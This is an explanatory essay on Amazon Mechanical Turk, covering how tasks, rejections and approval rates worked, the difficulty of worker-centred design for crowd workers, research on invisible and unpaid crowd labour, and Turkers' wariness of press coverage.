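# Why worker-centred design is hard for crowd workers: the case of Amazon Mechanical Turk

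## Mechanical Turk and the idea of worker-centred design

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace for very small jobs. Amazon launched it in November 2005 and, as Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) confirm, closed it permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon called the people and organisations that posted and paid for jobs "requesters" and those who did the jobs "workers". Many workers called themselves Turkers. They mostly did microwork, which is paid online work split into tasks that take seconds or minutes. Turkers were one group of crowd workers, people who do paid tasks offered online to a large, open pool of people.

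For nearly two decades, researchers have tried to design tools, rules and whole platforms around what crowd workers need, and Mechanical Turk is where they tried most. To understand why this turned out to be so hard, readers need some idea of how the platform ran from day to day.

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to find duplicate product listings on its own site. Many vendors sold through the site, and they often uploaded separate entries for the same product, so one search could return the same item several times. In *Operating an employer reputation system*, Silberman and Irani recount that Amazon's engineers judged the duplicates "insurmountable" for software and set up a website where employees could pick them out in spare work time. Amazon later opened the site to outsiders and added a way to pay them. Silberman and Irani ran Turkopticon, a website where Turkers reviewed requesters, and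 they write as allies of the workers, but their account of the mechanics agrees with Amazon's own manuals. Amazon named the service after a chess-playing automaton of 1769 that had a human chess master hidden in its cabinet, and gave it the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence".

Outside requesters soon found other uses. Turkers transcribed audio and business cards, tagged images, checked pictures against a content policy, answered surveys and marked the edges of a room in photographs to help a robot's vision software. Silberman and Irani sampled listings around 2016. One was a batch of 136,725 tasks that paid four cents each for finding pictures of particular estate agents, and another paid a cent for typing out the text in an image. Most tasks paid less than 50 cents.

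Machine learning needed this labour because a system that learns from examples usually needs someone to supply the right answers first. Even to spot a puppy among cats, which a person can do at a glance, a program had to learn from pictures that people had already labelled. Irani, writing about six years after the launch, describes how researchers who had relied on experts to fix the correct answers could now buy labels from a crowd. They could put the same question to several workers and treat the majority answer as "ground truth". Crowd work was also fast, since a thousand workers could do in a day what would take ten temporary staff a hundred days.

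### One task from posting to payment

In an example Amazon gave its customers, a requester's project to sort 10,000 photographs became 10,000 Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), the unit of work on Mechanical Turk. Each HIT was a single self-contained question, such as what colour the car in one picture was. Hundreds of people could work on the batch at once, and the requester could send each picture to several of them and compare their answers.

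The requester wrote a title and description and then chose the terms. Amazon's *HIT attributes* lists these as the reward, the time a worker had to finish, the number of workers who could answer each HIT, how long the HIT stayed available, the delay before the system approved submitted work by default, and any qualifications a worker had to hold. Suppose our requester offered three cents and five minutes, wanted three answers per picture, and accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, the example figure in Amazon's *Managing qualification types*.

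A worker found the batch in a long public list, which in 2016 showed ten groups of HITs to a page. She could sort it by pay, age or the number of HITs left. Before accepting a HIT, she could read its title, description, reward and time limit, and often preview the task, although some previews showed nothing useful. Once she accepted, a timer started. If the task was broken or slower than it looked, she could "return" it, and Amazon assured workers in its *FAQs* that returns did not affect their rating. If the timer ran out, the HIT went back to the list for someone else. When she submitted an answer, the system offered her another HIT of the same kind, so she could easily do a hundred in a row for a requester she knew nothing about.

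The requester then either approved the work, which released the reward, or rejected it, which left the work unpaid and lowered the worker's approval rate. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work automatically after a delay of up to 30 days, though some of the busiest requesters set the delay to a week or even a day or two.

Amazon charged the requester a fee on top of the reward. Under the final schedule in Amazon's *Pricing*, the fee was 20 per cent of the reward and any bonus, with a minimum of one cent per answer, so Amazon earned as much as the worker on a one-cent HIT. Our requester would pay workers $900 for 30,000 answers at three cents each. Twenty per cent of three cents is less than a cent, so the minimum would apply and Amazon would collect $300.

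In 2015 Amazon introduced a further 20 per cent surcharge on HITs that called for ten or more workers, and psychologists who ran surveys on the site protested. According to an Amazon email reproduced in *Mechanical Turk Quadruples Survey Fees, MTurkGate Ensues* (2015), a page from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, such HITs made up under 0.3 per cent of the total, and most were surveys and market research. Their share of the actual work was larger, because one survey HIT could hold hundreds of answers. Still, academics who met Turkers mainly through surveys were seeing an unusual part of the market.

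### Rejection

Requesters needed some way to refuse work. Without one, a person could click at random through thousands of HITs and collect the money, and Silberman and Irani concede that rejection prevented this fairly well. But little stopped requesters from rejecting work unfairly. The agreement in force in 2014 required payment for work done to the requester's "reasonable satisfaction", which Amazon did not define. The last version, Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, had stricter wording and allowed rejection only for "good cause". But the same document described the site as a venue, declined responsibility for disputes, and gave requesters ownership of the work as soon as a worker had done it. Requesters had to type a reason for each rejection, but in 2016 a single letter X was enough.

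A worker who objected could write to the requester, but this disclosed her name and email address, and often nobody answered. Irani quotes Dahn Tamir, a large requester, who explained that reading one worker's email cost more than the task had paid, and that the whole process had to run "on autopilot". Many requesters left the judging to software. In one common arrangement, two workers answered the same question, and if they disagreed, the program sent it to a third. Only the two workers whose answers matched got paid. This is a sensible way to clean data, but a careful worker could lose her pay because two other people had made the same mistake.

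*Taking a HIT*, by McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, gives the fullest picture of how Turkers saw all this. It analyses 1,092 comments that 391 Turkers in the United States wrote on a plain-English version of the participation agreement as it stood in November 2012. Of these, 437 concerned rejection. There were so many partly because two of the eight discussion topics were about rejected work. Those two topics drew 303 of the comments on rejection, and the other 134 came under topics such as contractor status and late payment. Commenters generally accepted rejection as fair for careless or dishonest work, but were angry when they lost pay because of other people's errors. One entered the completion code that a survey displayed and was not paid because the code was "old". Another was failed on a check of the translation part of a survey that had no translation part.

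### Why the approval rate mattered more than the pay

Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* defines the approval rate as the percentage of a worker's submitted assignments that requesters approved, where an assignment is one worker's attempt at one HIT. Because a single rejection can change the rate by many points when a worker has submitted few assignments, the system showed every worker's approval rate as 100 per cent until she had submitted 100. Amazon told requesters they could get round this grace period by also requiring more than 100 approved HITs. Requesters could also choose whether workers who fell short could see the HIT but not accept it, could not preview it, or could not see it in their search results at all.

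A single requester could do lasting damage to a Turker's approval rate. A Turker with 990 approvals from 1,000 submitted assignments has a rate of 99 per cent. If she then does 50 quick HITs at three cents each for a new requester whose software rejects them all, she loses $1.50. Her rate also falls to 990 out of 1,050, or about 94 per cent, so she can no longer take HITs that require 95 per cent. Leaving rounding aside, she would need 150 consecutive approvals to get back to 95 per cent and 4,950 to get back to 99.

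Workers could be furious over a task worth a penny. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010) quotes one who wrote, "I don't care about the penny I didn't earn." The worker was angry at Amazon for taking requesters' money and refusing to mediate. Another wanted a button to return a HIT as defective, so that a broken task would hurt the requester's reputation. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Turkers who labelled text for language researchers, found that they were still very concerned about their approval rates.

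Some years after the launch, Amazon further restricted access to tasks with a "Masters" label, which it awarded by a statistical method it never published. For a time, the ordinary web form limited tasks to Masters unless requesters knew how to change the setting. According to the 2023 survey, Amazon stopped granting the label in 2019, so Masters-only HITs excluded everyone who had joined since. Amazon kept instructions for earning the label on its help page for workers until the platform's last summer.

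Requesters knew far more about workers than workers knew about them. A requester saw a worker's account number rather than a name, but Amazon's *Manage Workers* lists the worker's approval rate on that requester's own tasks, any block, and scores on tests the requester had set. Large requesters also kept their own databases. In 2010 workers could not see how often a requester rejected work, and McInnis and colleagues found in 2016 that the site still did not show a requester's past rejections, pay rates or time on the platform. A requester with a bad reputation could delete the account and open another, whereas a successful worker had years of approvals tied to one account, and a new worker was shut out of much of the market. Amazon later showed workers each requester's approval rate, which partly reduced this imbalance.

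Requesters also struggled to tell careful workers from careless ones. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist who studied the platform, argued in 2010 that it had become a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good from bad before they pay. Requesters offered everyone the price of careless work, so careful workers left and the price fell again. He argued that workers had the same problem with requesters, and that good workers avoided every new one for fear of a scam. He later thought that changes to the site had improved matters, though Silberman and Irani doubted that workers had seen much improvement.

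### Worker-centred design and where it came from

Worker-centred design means designing tools, platforms or rules from workers' own account of their needs, with workers taking part. This asks for more than the repairs that many designers quickly thought of when they looked at Mechanical Turk's problems. More commonly, a designer studies the people who will use a system and then argues for their interests in their absence. Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, discuss this as user advocacy and report a long-standing complaint that the designer appears to be a neutral expert who merely conveys what users want, when in fact the designer has chosen what to convey.

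Designers in the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, by contrast, sided with workers. As employers brought computers into the workplace, these designers formed long partnerships with worker groups and trade unions, and they wanted the new systems to increase workers' skill and power rather than erode them. According to Irani and Silberman, they pursued this through the computer system, the way the organisation ran, and the law. They had good reason to go beyond the software, since a system that gives a clerk more discretion does her little good if her manager can withdraw it the following week.

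That way of working rests on conditions so ordinary in a unionised workplace that they are easy to overlook:

- Someone can say who the workers are and roughly how many.
- They share a workplace, where a designer can watch the job and colleagues can compare notes.
- Some body can speak for them and answers to them for what it says.
- An employer sits across the table with the authority to change things.
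- Workers can give time to meetings and trials without losing income they need.

Mechanical Turk met none of these conditions in full. Nobody outside Amazon could count the workforce. The company reported more than 500,000 workers in 2011, while outsiders a few years later estimated that there were about 50,000 active workers. Turkers worked at their own computers and had no shared workplace, but they built forums, such as Turker Nation and MTurk Grind, that served some of them as something like one. A day's thread of worthwhile HITs could run past a thousand posts, and Silberman and Irani report that workers seldom earned much until they had found a forum. But each forum had its own politics, they sometimes feuded, and none had a mandate to speak for Turkers as a whole.

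It is unclear whom such a body would have bargained with. Amazon maintained that it was not a party to the work, and its agreement made every worker an independent contractor. There were tens of thousands of requesters, but a 2015 study that Silberman and Irani cite found that a tenth of them posted 98 per cent of the tasks, so a few large requesters might have bargained with it. However, those requesters could leave, and the two largest, CrowdFlower and CrowdSource, eventually built their own platforms and moved their tasks there.

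Time was perhaps the least visible of the missing conditions. Turkers were paid by the piece, so they earned nothing while talking to a designer unless the designer paid them. In 2008, Irani and Silberman used Mechanical Turk to ask Turkers to imagine a bill of rights for themselves. This was practical, but it made taking part another HIT, with the researchers as requesters and only those Turkers who happened to pick it up as respondents. The answers shared some complaints, such as uncertain payment and arbitrary rejection, but they were diverse and sometimes contradicted one another. A union would have had some procedure for settling such differences before it met the designers, but here the researchers had to interpret them as best they could.

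Four obstacles recur in attempts to apply worker-centred design to Mechanical Turk. The workforce was large and kept changing, its members differed widely in their circumstances and wishes, the people who benefited from the work rarely saw who did it, and many Turkers did not want publicity. Researchers disagree about which of these obstacles matters most and whether design is the right way to address them. Some think the root problem is that nobody sees crowd workers, and that the remedy is to make them and their conditions visible. Others think crowd workers are too varied, and too many of them too wary of publicity, for any designer or campaigner to speak on their behalf. Still others think the obstacle is power, because requesters and Amazon controlled pay, the rejection of work and the rules, and no tool designed with workers could change that by itself.

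## The case for making crowd workers visible

People who believe invisibility is the root of crowd workers' troubles draw on pre-Mechanical Turk studies of offices, hospitals and telephone exchanges. In the 1990s, companies were redesigning jobs around computers, usually based on charts and measurements of what employees did. Researchers who watched the employees found that the charts left out much of their work.

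Michael Muller, for example, studied directory-assistance operators at the American telephone company US West. Nardi (1998) recounts in *A Web on the Wind* that managers thought the job was routine, and designers had built a partly automated system around a standard call. But callers often had only a vague idea of what to ask for, and operators had to help them work it out. Muller and his colleagues redesigned the system using a method that let participants lay out the work with simple visual tools. Customers and operators both preferred the new version to the first prototype, and each call took less of an operator's time.

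This is roughly what advocates of visibility hope for. Nobody at US West had meant to make the operators' work harder, and once managers could see what operators did, they acted on it. The better design also saved the company money, which helped.

### How work drops out of sight

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman offered an explanation in a 1995 article. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Making work visible*, she argued that distance allows people to form crude pictures of others' work. This may be a distance in rank or social position, or between a technology's designers and its users. Lawyers at one firm, for instance, thought their paralegals were doing a simple task when it took a good deal of interpretation. Suchman compared descriptions of work to maps, which always leave things out, and the person who draws the map chooses what to omit. She therefore thought that being able to describe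 their own work gave workers some power.

Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, begin from the claim that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". People infer that work has happened from signs such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the signs that count vary with the setting. Nardi, who introduced the journal issue in which the article appeared, lists three ways in which they think work disappears:

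- An employer treats the worker as a non-person, as often happens to domestic servants.
- The work fades into the background, as much of nursing does.
- Managers look only at numbers that stand in for the people and what they do.

Mechanical Turk had all three to some degree. Requesters knew workers only by account numbers, the finished labels were no longer visible once they were built into software, and an approval rate summarised years of work.

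Either the worker or the work can also be invisible without the other. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic texts about management, sorts the cases in Star and Strauss's article by whether the worker, the product or both are out of sight. A requester saw the label a Turker gave a photograph but not the Turker, and saw neither her nor her work when she spent twenty minutes looking for a task worth doing.

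None of these writers concluded that all work should be visible. Suchman described airline ground staff who tracked planes to coordinate with one another, while management used the same tracking to evaluate them. The staff had some leeway between what the schedule demanded and what it took to get a plane off the ground, and a tracking system could take that leeway away. Star and Strauss warned that newer technologies, such as badges that report an employee's location, might let managers monitor even highly skilled and creative work.

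Nurses have tried to gain recognition without being monitored. *Classifying Nursing Work* describes a catalogue of nursing "interventions", originally about 336, meant to show the range of what nurses do. Its designers wanted more legitimacy for nursing but feared surveillance, so they named each intervention but did not specify its steps.

### How requesters came to treat people as computation

Irani and Silberman, in *Turkopticon* (2013), applied this line of thought to Mechanical Turk. They argue that the platform relied on hiding its workers. Besides a web form, Amazon offered requesters an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. A requester's program could post tasks, collect the answers and carry on without anyone at the requester's end dealing with a worker. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the service in 2006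 as "human-as-a-service", by analogy with software that companies rent over the internet. Programmers who rent software need to know only how to send a request and read the reply, and need not care which machine runs the software or who looks after that machine. Irani and Silberman think Mechanical Turk extended this attitude to people.

Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, notes that requesters received each answer with only the worker's account number and the time she had taken. Because requesters screened workers with filters such as the approval rate instead of interviewing them, they could have thousands of people at work within hours.

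Because requesters paid by result, they owed nothing for training, equipment or the time between tasks, and had few reasons left to think about workers. An ordinary employer who designs a task badly pays for the hours it wastes, but on Mechanical Turk the workers bore much of that cost. Dahn Tamir, the large requester who wanted everything to run on autopilot, told Irani he liked being able to try things out because a badly framed question cost him only a few dollars.

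Some requesters treated even workers' complaints as data. The head of one crowdsourcing start-up, whom Irani and Silberman call Rick, said his team read messages from workers as a sign of how well its software was judging answers. If a task drew many disputes, the team considered changing the software, but it rarely reversed past decisions, so a worker's complaint could improve the system without getting her paid.

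These arrangements let a requester hire thousands of people without having to think about hours, wages or injuries, as an employer normally must. According to Irani and Silberman, forms and code helped requesters see themselves as builders of innovative technology rather than as employers unconcerned with working conditions.

The evidence for this comes from four years of running Turkopticon, open-ended interviews with four requesters, many less formal conversations, and industry events. It is good evidence of how requesters used the system and talked about it, but weaker evidence that they would have behaved better had they known more about their workers, because Irani and Silberman did not compare requesters who knew their workers with those who did not. They also mention that Amazon had little reason to put workers' needs first, since it earned fees on the volume of tasks and had more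 workers than it needed. That cause has little to do with whether requesters could see the workers.

Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Mechanical Turk, defended workers' anonymity to Irani in 2009, saying it made hiring efficient and prevented discrimination by race or gender. Her point about discrimination is serious, since requesters who see a worker's name and photograph can use them to discriminate. But requesters could still discriminate by nationality, although anonymity made it harder. At one meetup, Irani heard young engineers joke that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch workers in India who had misreported their location.

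### Who gained from hidden workers

Irani also argues that hiding workers could make a start-up more valuable to investors. At an industry panel she attended, the head of a crowdsourcing company asked whether he ran a labour business or a software business. A venture capitalist replied that software companies had a higher "multiplier", the number by which investors multiply a figure such as revenue to roughly estimate a company's worth. He added that he had hoped he was investing in "a technology company and not a labor company". Two firms with the same revenue could therefore get different valuations if investors saw one as a technology company and the other as a labour company. Irani concludes that crowdsourcing firms had good reason to stress their automatic management and their steady supply of replaceable workers. The exchange is evidence that the label mattered to one investor, but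 not of how much it raised any company's valuation.

Her other explanation is embarrassment. When Mechanical Turk opened, the blogger Stig Hammond recalled an office where a program for handling email had broken down. He had asked a well-regarded colleague, Wamique, to sort the messages by hand, and felt bad about giving him such mindless work. The office began calling Wamique the "Human API". Irani reads the story as a small crisis in a workplace whose staff liked to think of it as creative and free of hierarchy. Mechanical Turk offered a way to avoid such discomfort, because the dull work could go to people Hammond would never have to meet.

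Distance also made it easy to believe convenient things about Turkers. When low pay came up at industry events, advocates of crowdsourcing replied that nobody forced Turkers to work, that they did it for fun, or that they lived in countries where a few dollars bought a lot. These answers are not very consistent with one another. In the surveys that Irani and Silberman cite, nearly half of Turkers lived in the United States, and a significant minority used the income for household expenses. Irani argues that requesters could keep telling these stories because they never saw the workers. One could object that people at these events did have a chance to consider working conditions and, by her own account, usually moved on to the next exciting project.

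If Irani is right, making crowd workers visible will be harder than it was to make operators visible at US West, which gained by finding out what they did. A start-up that investors valued as a software company might lose by drawing attention to its workers, so information alone would not persuade its managers to do it.

### Ghost work and the unpaid third

In 2019 the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the term "ghost work" in a book of that name, which drew on in-depth interviews with crowd workers. According to *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021), the book argues that companies had shifted much of the labour employers used to handle on to workers, who had to find their next job, work out how to do it, and make sure they were paid. The book also points out that most consumers do not know that people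 help to run the artificial intelligence services they use. For example, workers may have labelled posts so that Facebook's feed would not recommend hate speech, or transcribed recordings so that Amazon's voice assistant would understand its users better.

Interviews could show that workers did these unpaid chores but not how long the chores took. To measure that time, Toxtli and colleagues built a browser plug-in and paid 100 Turkers $10 each to use it for a week. They recruited the workers through a HIT and mailing lists of participants in their earlier studies. Forty-five of the workers were in India and 41 in the United States. Seventy-three were men, and the group's median age was 30. The workers completed 40,903 HITs in the week.

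The plug-in recorded when a worker accepted and submitted each HIT, which Mechanical Turk page she had in front of her, and whether she was moving the mouse, scrolling or typing. It checked her queue of accepted tasks every 30 seconds and took her daily earnings from her account page. It did not record what she typed. The researchers counted the following as unpaid work time:

- searching for HITs, previewing them, and watching the pages of particular requesters for new ones
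- managing the queue and checking qualifications
- writing to requesters
- starting a HIT and then returning it
- working on a HIT until its timer ran out, which forfeited the pay
- checking whether money had come in

Toxtli and colleagues left reading instructions and taking breaks out of their count of unpaid work. Gray and Suri count both as invisible labour, but other researchers treat them as part of paid work, so Toxtli and colleagues timed them with the plug-in but counted them as neither paid nor unpaid. The plug-in tracked only activity on Mechanical Turk and in its HITs, so time on worker forums did not count as unpaid work. Their list of unpaid work also omits rejected work. They say they preferred to undercount so that nobody could dismiss them as activists who exaggerate.

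Even so, they found that the median worker spent 33 minutes a day on unpaid activities and 1 hour 7 minutes on HITs, which makes a third of her time unpaid. Median hourly pay was $3.76 if one counts only the time on HITs, and $2.83 if one adds the unpaid time, a fall of about 25 per cent. (The fall need not match the unpaid third, because the worker with the median wage is not necessarily the one with the median share of unpaid time.)

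The time lost to HITs that timed out was very uneven. Only 37 per cent of the workers ran out of time on a HIT. Their median loss was 4.5 minutes a day, but the mean was 32 minutes. Those who lost the most time tended to have accepted many HITs at once, probably to stop others from taking them, and then could not finish them all. Far more workers, 92 per cent, returned a HIT after starting it, and none of the workers opened Amazon's help pages.

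Experience may have reduced unpaid time. The 21 workers who had done HITs reserved for Amazon's "Masters" spent about 20 per cent of their time unpaid, compared with 43 per cent for the rest. Toxtli and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because the group was small. Masters may have known better how to avoid wasting time, and more of them used software tools. They may also have spent less time searching because they could take HITs that others could not.

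"About a third" is best taken as a rough estimate, and quite possibly a low one. The study lasted a week, and workers could see daily graphs of how they were spending their time, which may have changed what they did. The reported medians are also inconsistent. The median unpaid time for the whole sample was 33 minutes a day, but when the researchers grouped workers by how they felt about their unpaid time, every group had a higher median. Those who thought they spent far too much time on it had a median of 2 hours 23 minutes. The median for a whole sample cannot be lower than the medians of all its parts, so either the researchers calculated the two sets of figures differently or one of them is wrong.

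The study nonetheless provides the best argument that requesters' ignorance itself did harm. A conscientious requester who wanted to pay the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour might time only the task. A worker who spent a third of her time unpaid would then earn about $4.83 an hour from such tasks. The requester would underpay her by a third without meaning to, because the unpaid time did not appear anywhere the requester would look. Toxtli and colleagues did not test whether requesters who learned of the unpaid time would pay for it.

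### Visible to whom?

Star and Strauss ask to whom work should be visible. For crowd workers, the answers include employers, other workers, journalists, labour organisers and watchdogs. In *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, Irani and Silberman (writing as Irani-Silberman) describe Mechanical Turk as a system that cut workers off from all of these groups. Each separation did a different kind of damage and would take different information to repair.

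Requesters needed to know how long their tasks really took and where their instructions went wrong. Toxtli and colleagues suggest showing them a chart of the unpaid time that a task creates, modelled on GitHub's displays of who contributed what to a piece of software. They add that such charts could lead to unhealthy competition between workers or help requesters to watch and mistreat them. A record of every minute in which a worker moved her mouse would also let requesters monitor her time very closely.

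Other workers wanted to know which requesters paid fairly and on time. They did not need timesheets for this, and they could share the information with one another without becoming more visible to requesters. The review site Turkopticon let workers expose requesters' conduct, and it partly masked reviewers' email addresses because workers feared retaliation.

Designers and researchers need to learn the job in more detail, as Muller and his colleagues did at US West, but they risk assuming that the workers they happen to hear from are typical. Irani and Silberman still had "no unified image of what workers are like" after 67 Turkers answered their bill-of-rights question, and they built their site around the few complaints that many respondents shared.

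The public and the state can change the rules for everyone, and to do so they mostly need facts about the work rather than personal knowledge of individual workers. Irani and Silberman cite *Donovan v. DialAmerica*, a 1985 American case about people who worked at home and were paid for each telephone number they looked up. The company called them independent contractors, but the courts decided that they were employees with a right to the minimum wage. The courts based this decision on the working arrangement, and the workers did not need to be publicly known. Official statistics can have a similar effect. In 2013, labour statisticians agreed internationally to start measuring unpaid work such as housework in official surveys, and Toxtli and colleagues credit the change with influencing later policy. They hope that figures on crowd workers' unpaid time could do the same.

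One objection to "making workers visible" is that the phrase doesn't specify what should be visible, or to whom. A Turker might be glad for a labour ministry to know how much she earned but horrified if a requester found out that she had complained. Irani and Silberman hid reviewers' addresses from requesters while hoping to make working conditions visible to "technologists, policy makers, and the media", and they planned to give Turkopticon's users more visibility to the press. But requesters and people at Amazon also read the news, so information meant for one audience easily reaches another. This is one reason some Turkers objected to press coverage.

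An audience does not always act on what it sees, either. Amazon's executives evidently knew that the system had problems. According to Irani-Silberman, when people asked the executives why they did not fix it, they pointed to Turkopticon, among others, and replied that "the community" handled the problems.

Defenders of making crowd workers visible can reasonably answer the charge of confusion by saying that visibility always meant showing particular things to particular people, as the nurses did when they published the names of their interventions but kept the steps to themselves. Pay, unpaid time and requesters' behaviour can be public while workers' identities stay private unless the workers choose to reveal them. Irani and Silberman largely worked this way. They asked Turkers for permission before putting their bill-of-rights answers online, and later let reviewers pick their own screen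 names.

This answer changes the original claim, however. A Turker could not hide her approval rate from a requester, and she had no reliable way to get the same requester to notice the half-hour she had lost on a broken task. If that is the grievance, she was already partly visible but lacked control over what requesters saw, and publicity alone would not give her that control.

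## The case that crowd workers are too varied and too wary of publicity to be spoken for

Some Turkers did not want anyone to make them more visible. When reporters sought interviews on r/mturk, a Reddit forum, the first reply was often unenthusiastic. Du and Lease (2022) collected these exchanges in *Voices of Workers* and used them to explain why crowd workers are so hard to represent, let alone design for.

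### Twenty-six threads

Caifan Du and Matthew Lease, of the University of Texas at Austin, followed several online forums for crowd workers. On r/mturk, which had more than 80,000 members in September 2021, they noticed that journalists and the occasional researcher kept asking Turkers to talk about their work, and that Turkers kept rebuffing them. They found more of these threads by searching the forum for "journalist" and "interview", and also collected 12 threads in which Turkers discussed news stories about crowd work. This gave them 26 threads from about six years, with between three and 89 comments each. Twenty-one accounts had started the threads, and five threads were repeat requests from the same posters. Only five accounts appeared in more than one discussion, so the hostility can't have come from just a few regulars.

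Du and Lease then used thematic analysis, a method of sorting text into recurring ideas. They drew up no categories beforehand. They read each thread as one conversation and gave every comment a code (a short note of what it meant in context), or several if it was long. They grouped the codes into themes, checked the themes against all the comments, and dropped a few codes that fitted no theme or came up too rarely. This is a good way to learn what reasons people give, but it does not show how common each reason was, and Du and Lease report no counts. Dropping rare codes is also slightly awkward in a study of how varied Turkers were, because the views of unusual workers are the most likely to be lost.

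The coding also depended on judging tone, which is difficult on a forum full of sarcasm. One Turker, commenting on an article that compared crowd work platforms to sweatshops, wrote that "digital underclass" was the best description of turking so far. Du and Lease take this as a sarcastic dig at the article. They may be right, but if the Turker meant it, the Turker was endorsing the kind of coverage that others on the forum hated.

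The threads probably also make Turkers look more hostile to interviews than they were. A Turker who was happy to talk could message the reporter privately, so only the refusals would appear in public. One Turker had just given the New York Times a 70-minute interview, and another had spoken to journalists twice. The threads are good evidence of why some Turkers refused, but poor evidence of how many did.

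### Why Turkers turned reporters away

The first replies were mostly about money. "How much does this HIT pay?" one Turker asked. Another explained that an hour's earnings could decide whether he paid the electricity bill on time. A third Turker complained that every three or four months a reporter turned up and asked them to answer questions for free, when answering questions was how they made a living. Several told the reporter to post a HIT.

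Researchers can meet this objection by paying. Journalists often cannot, because many news organisations forbid payment for interviews. The reporters of *Planet Money*, an American radio programme about economics, got round this rule in an episode carried by KALW (2015), a San Francisco station. They posted a task that involved listening to their podcast, and hid among the audio files a message asking Turkers to write in about their jobs. Some did, and at least one then talked on air. Some of the Turkers who refused on r/mturk may therefore have been responding to the way reporters asked.

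Payment does not guarantee frank answers, though. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, the 2023 survey of Turkers who labelled text, nearly half the workers said they had lied when asked demographic questions. A designer who wants to know how many Turkers are disabled or raising children therefore cannot rely on paying them to answer. Du and Lease avoided both problems by reading what Turkers had already written. But this put people who had said they disliked attention into a research paper. Du and Lease removed the usernames but do not report asking permission.

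Turkers with experience of interviews had a different complaint. One who had spoken to journalists twice reported being misrepresented both times and ruled out doing it again. Another wrote that reporters promised to tell the workers' side and then produced a "smear campaign", and listed three articles as proof. The journalist in that thread replied with academic research suggesting that Turkers needed some visibility for their conditions to improve. One Turker was unpersuaded and trusted personal experience over somebody else's theory, and another accused both academics and journalists of using the lowest-paid workers to make a sob story about everyone.

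Many Turkers suspected that reporters had decided on the story in advance. One said they interviewed either complete beginners or people chosen to fit an agenda. Another said forum members had seen the same article repeatedly and knew what each new one would say. The complaint also appeared outside Reddit, on the forum MTurk Crowd. In a thread there called *Mturk Article*, mordea welcomed a report that put the true hourly rate between $4 and $8. Another member agreed that this was a slight improvement, but said every publication so far had made the whole workforce look content with $3.

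The words in these stories also caused offence. One article called gig work "digital slavery" and crowd work "click farms", and a Turker on r/mturk objected to the slavery comparison. Du and Lease agree, calling the term misleading, demeaning and racially charged. Turkers were also quick to correct reporters who called them "MTurks" or "Amazonians", explaining that MTurk was the platform and they were workers.

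Other Turkers objected to any publicity, favourable or not. One said, "Talking to journalists is literally putting your income at risk for no reason." Another argued that articles about exploitation would make crowd work look unethical and drive requesters away, while favourable articles would bring in new workers to compete for a limited supply of HITs.

Together, these two fears are a reason to avoid any press coverage, good or bad, but Du and Lease point out that the reasoning is one-sided. Bad press might also put off rival workers, and good press might attract requesters. A Turker's income depended on the number of decent HITs per person who wanted them, and publicity could raise or lower that number. Still, someone who was getting by had little reason to risk a change, and either fear could keep people from talking even if it was mistaken.

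Some Turkers were also afraid of Amazon, a fear that Du and Lease do not discuss. The Atlantic (2018) interviewed a 29-year-old in southern Ohio who spent 30 hours a week on Mechanical Turk. She gave only her first name, Erica, because she had read on Reddit that Amazon had suspended the accounts of people who criticised it. Amazon did not reply when the magazine asked about the suspensions. Erica had no way to check the claim, and if her account had been suspended, she would have lost her whole record of approvals.

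### Ninety-seven cents an hour

In November 2019 the New York Times brought many of these complaints together in an article by its reporter Andy Newman, headlined "I Found Work on an Amazon Website. I Made 97 Cents an Hour". Over several weeks that September he had completed 221 HITs in just over eight hours and earned $7.83. He tagged photographs of building workers according to whether they wore hard hats, at a cent each, and rated pictures for how patriotic or elitist they looked.

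TurkerView, a website where Turkers reviewed requesters and recorded how much their tasks paid, responded on its blog on 18 November with a post satirically headlined "Writer who never learned to drive works for Uber. Makes $0.97/hr". The point was that anyone earns little at a job they have not learned to do. Du and Lease cite the post when they suggest that popular accounts of turking give too little attention to the skill it requires.

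On the same day, the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis, whom Newman had quoted, made a similar case at more length in *Mechanical Turk, 97 cents per hour, and common reporting biases* (2019). He argued that the tasks newcomers find easily are the low-paid and badly designed ones that experienced workers leave behind when they compete for the good ones. He was certain that experienced Turkers earned ten times as much as beginners, though he gave no figures to support this. He also warned that the most active workers did a very large share of the work. In his own demographic surveys, which each person could answer only once a month, 5 per cent of the participants supplied half the responses. Reporters may therefore need to interview quite different people depending on whether they want to describe the typical Turker or the typical hour of turking.

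These objections are fair to the headline, since many readers would have taken 97 cents for an ordinary wage, but less fair to the article. Newman called himself a novice and reported that the most proficient Turkers made more than $12 an hour with the help of scripts, small programs that caught good HITs as they appeared. He interviewed a woman who had given up a second job at McDonald's to turk for about $5 a day and loved it, and another who turked at least 50 hours a week to help pay for her husband's insulin. A third, who used scripts herself, thought turking was great as a sideline but worried about people trying to live on it.

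Not all of Newman's troubles were a beginner's mistakes. A requester called Vision owed him 40 cents for eight sets of photographs, paid him 25, and ignored two messages. A more experienced Turker might have known to avoid Vision, but experience would not have helped him recover the money.

TurkerView mocked a story about low pay, but it also pressed requesters to pay more. Its guidelines for 2020 classed a task as "underpaid" if it paid less than the federal minimum wage plus 15 per cent for self-employment tax, or about $8.34 an hour. A "fair" task had to pay at least the highest minimum wage of any American state, plus the same 15 per cent. The site also offered to help researchers explain to their funders why this mattered.

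Du and Lease call the kind of coverage that Turkers disliked "parachute journalism", meaning quick, one-dimensional, clichéd reports by people who drop into a place they do not know, often with the story already decided. They blame tight deadlines and a lack of local knowledge, not bad faith. Short deadlines and unfamiliarity do more damage when outsiders can see so little of the platform. Newman's article fits the description only in part, since he spent weeks on it and found workers who disagreed with one another. But eight hours of HITs is very little experience of the work, and Turkers on r/mturk repeatedly questioned whether even a couple of weeks was enough.

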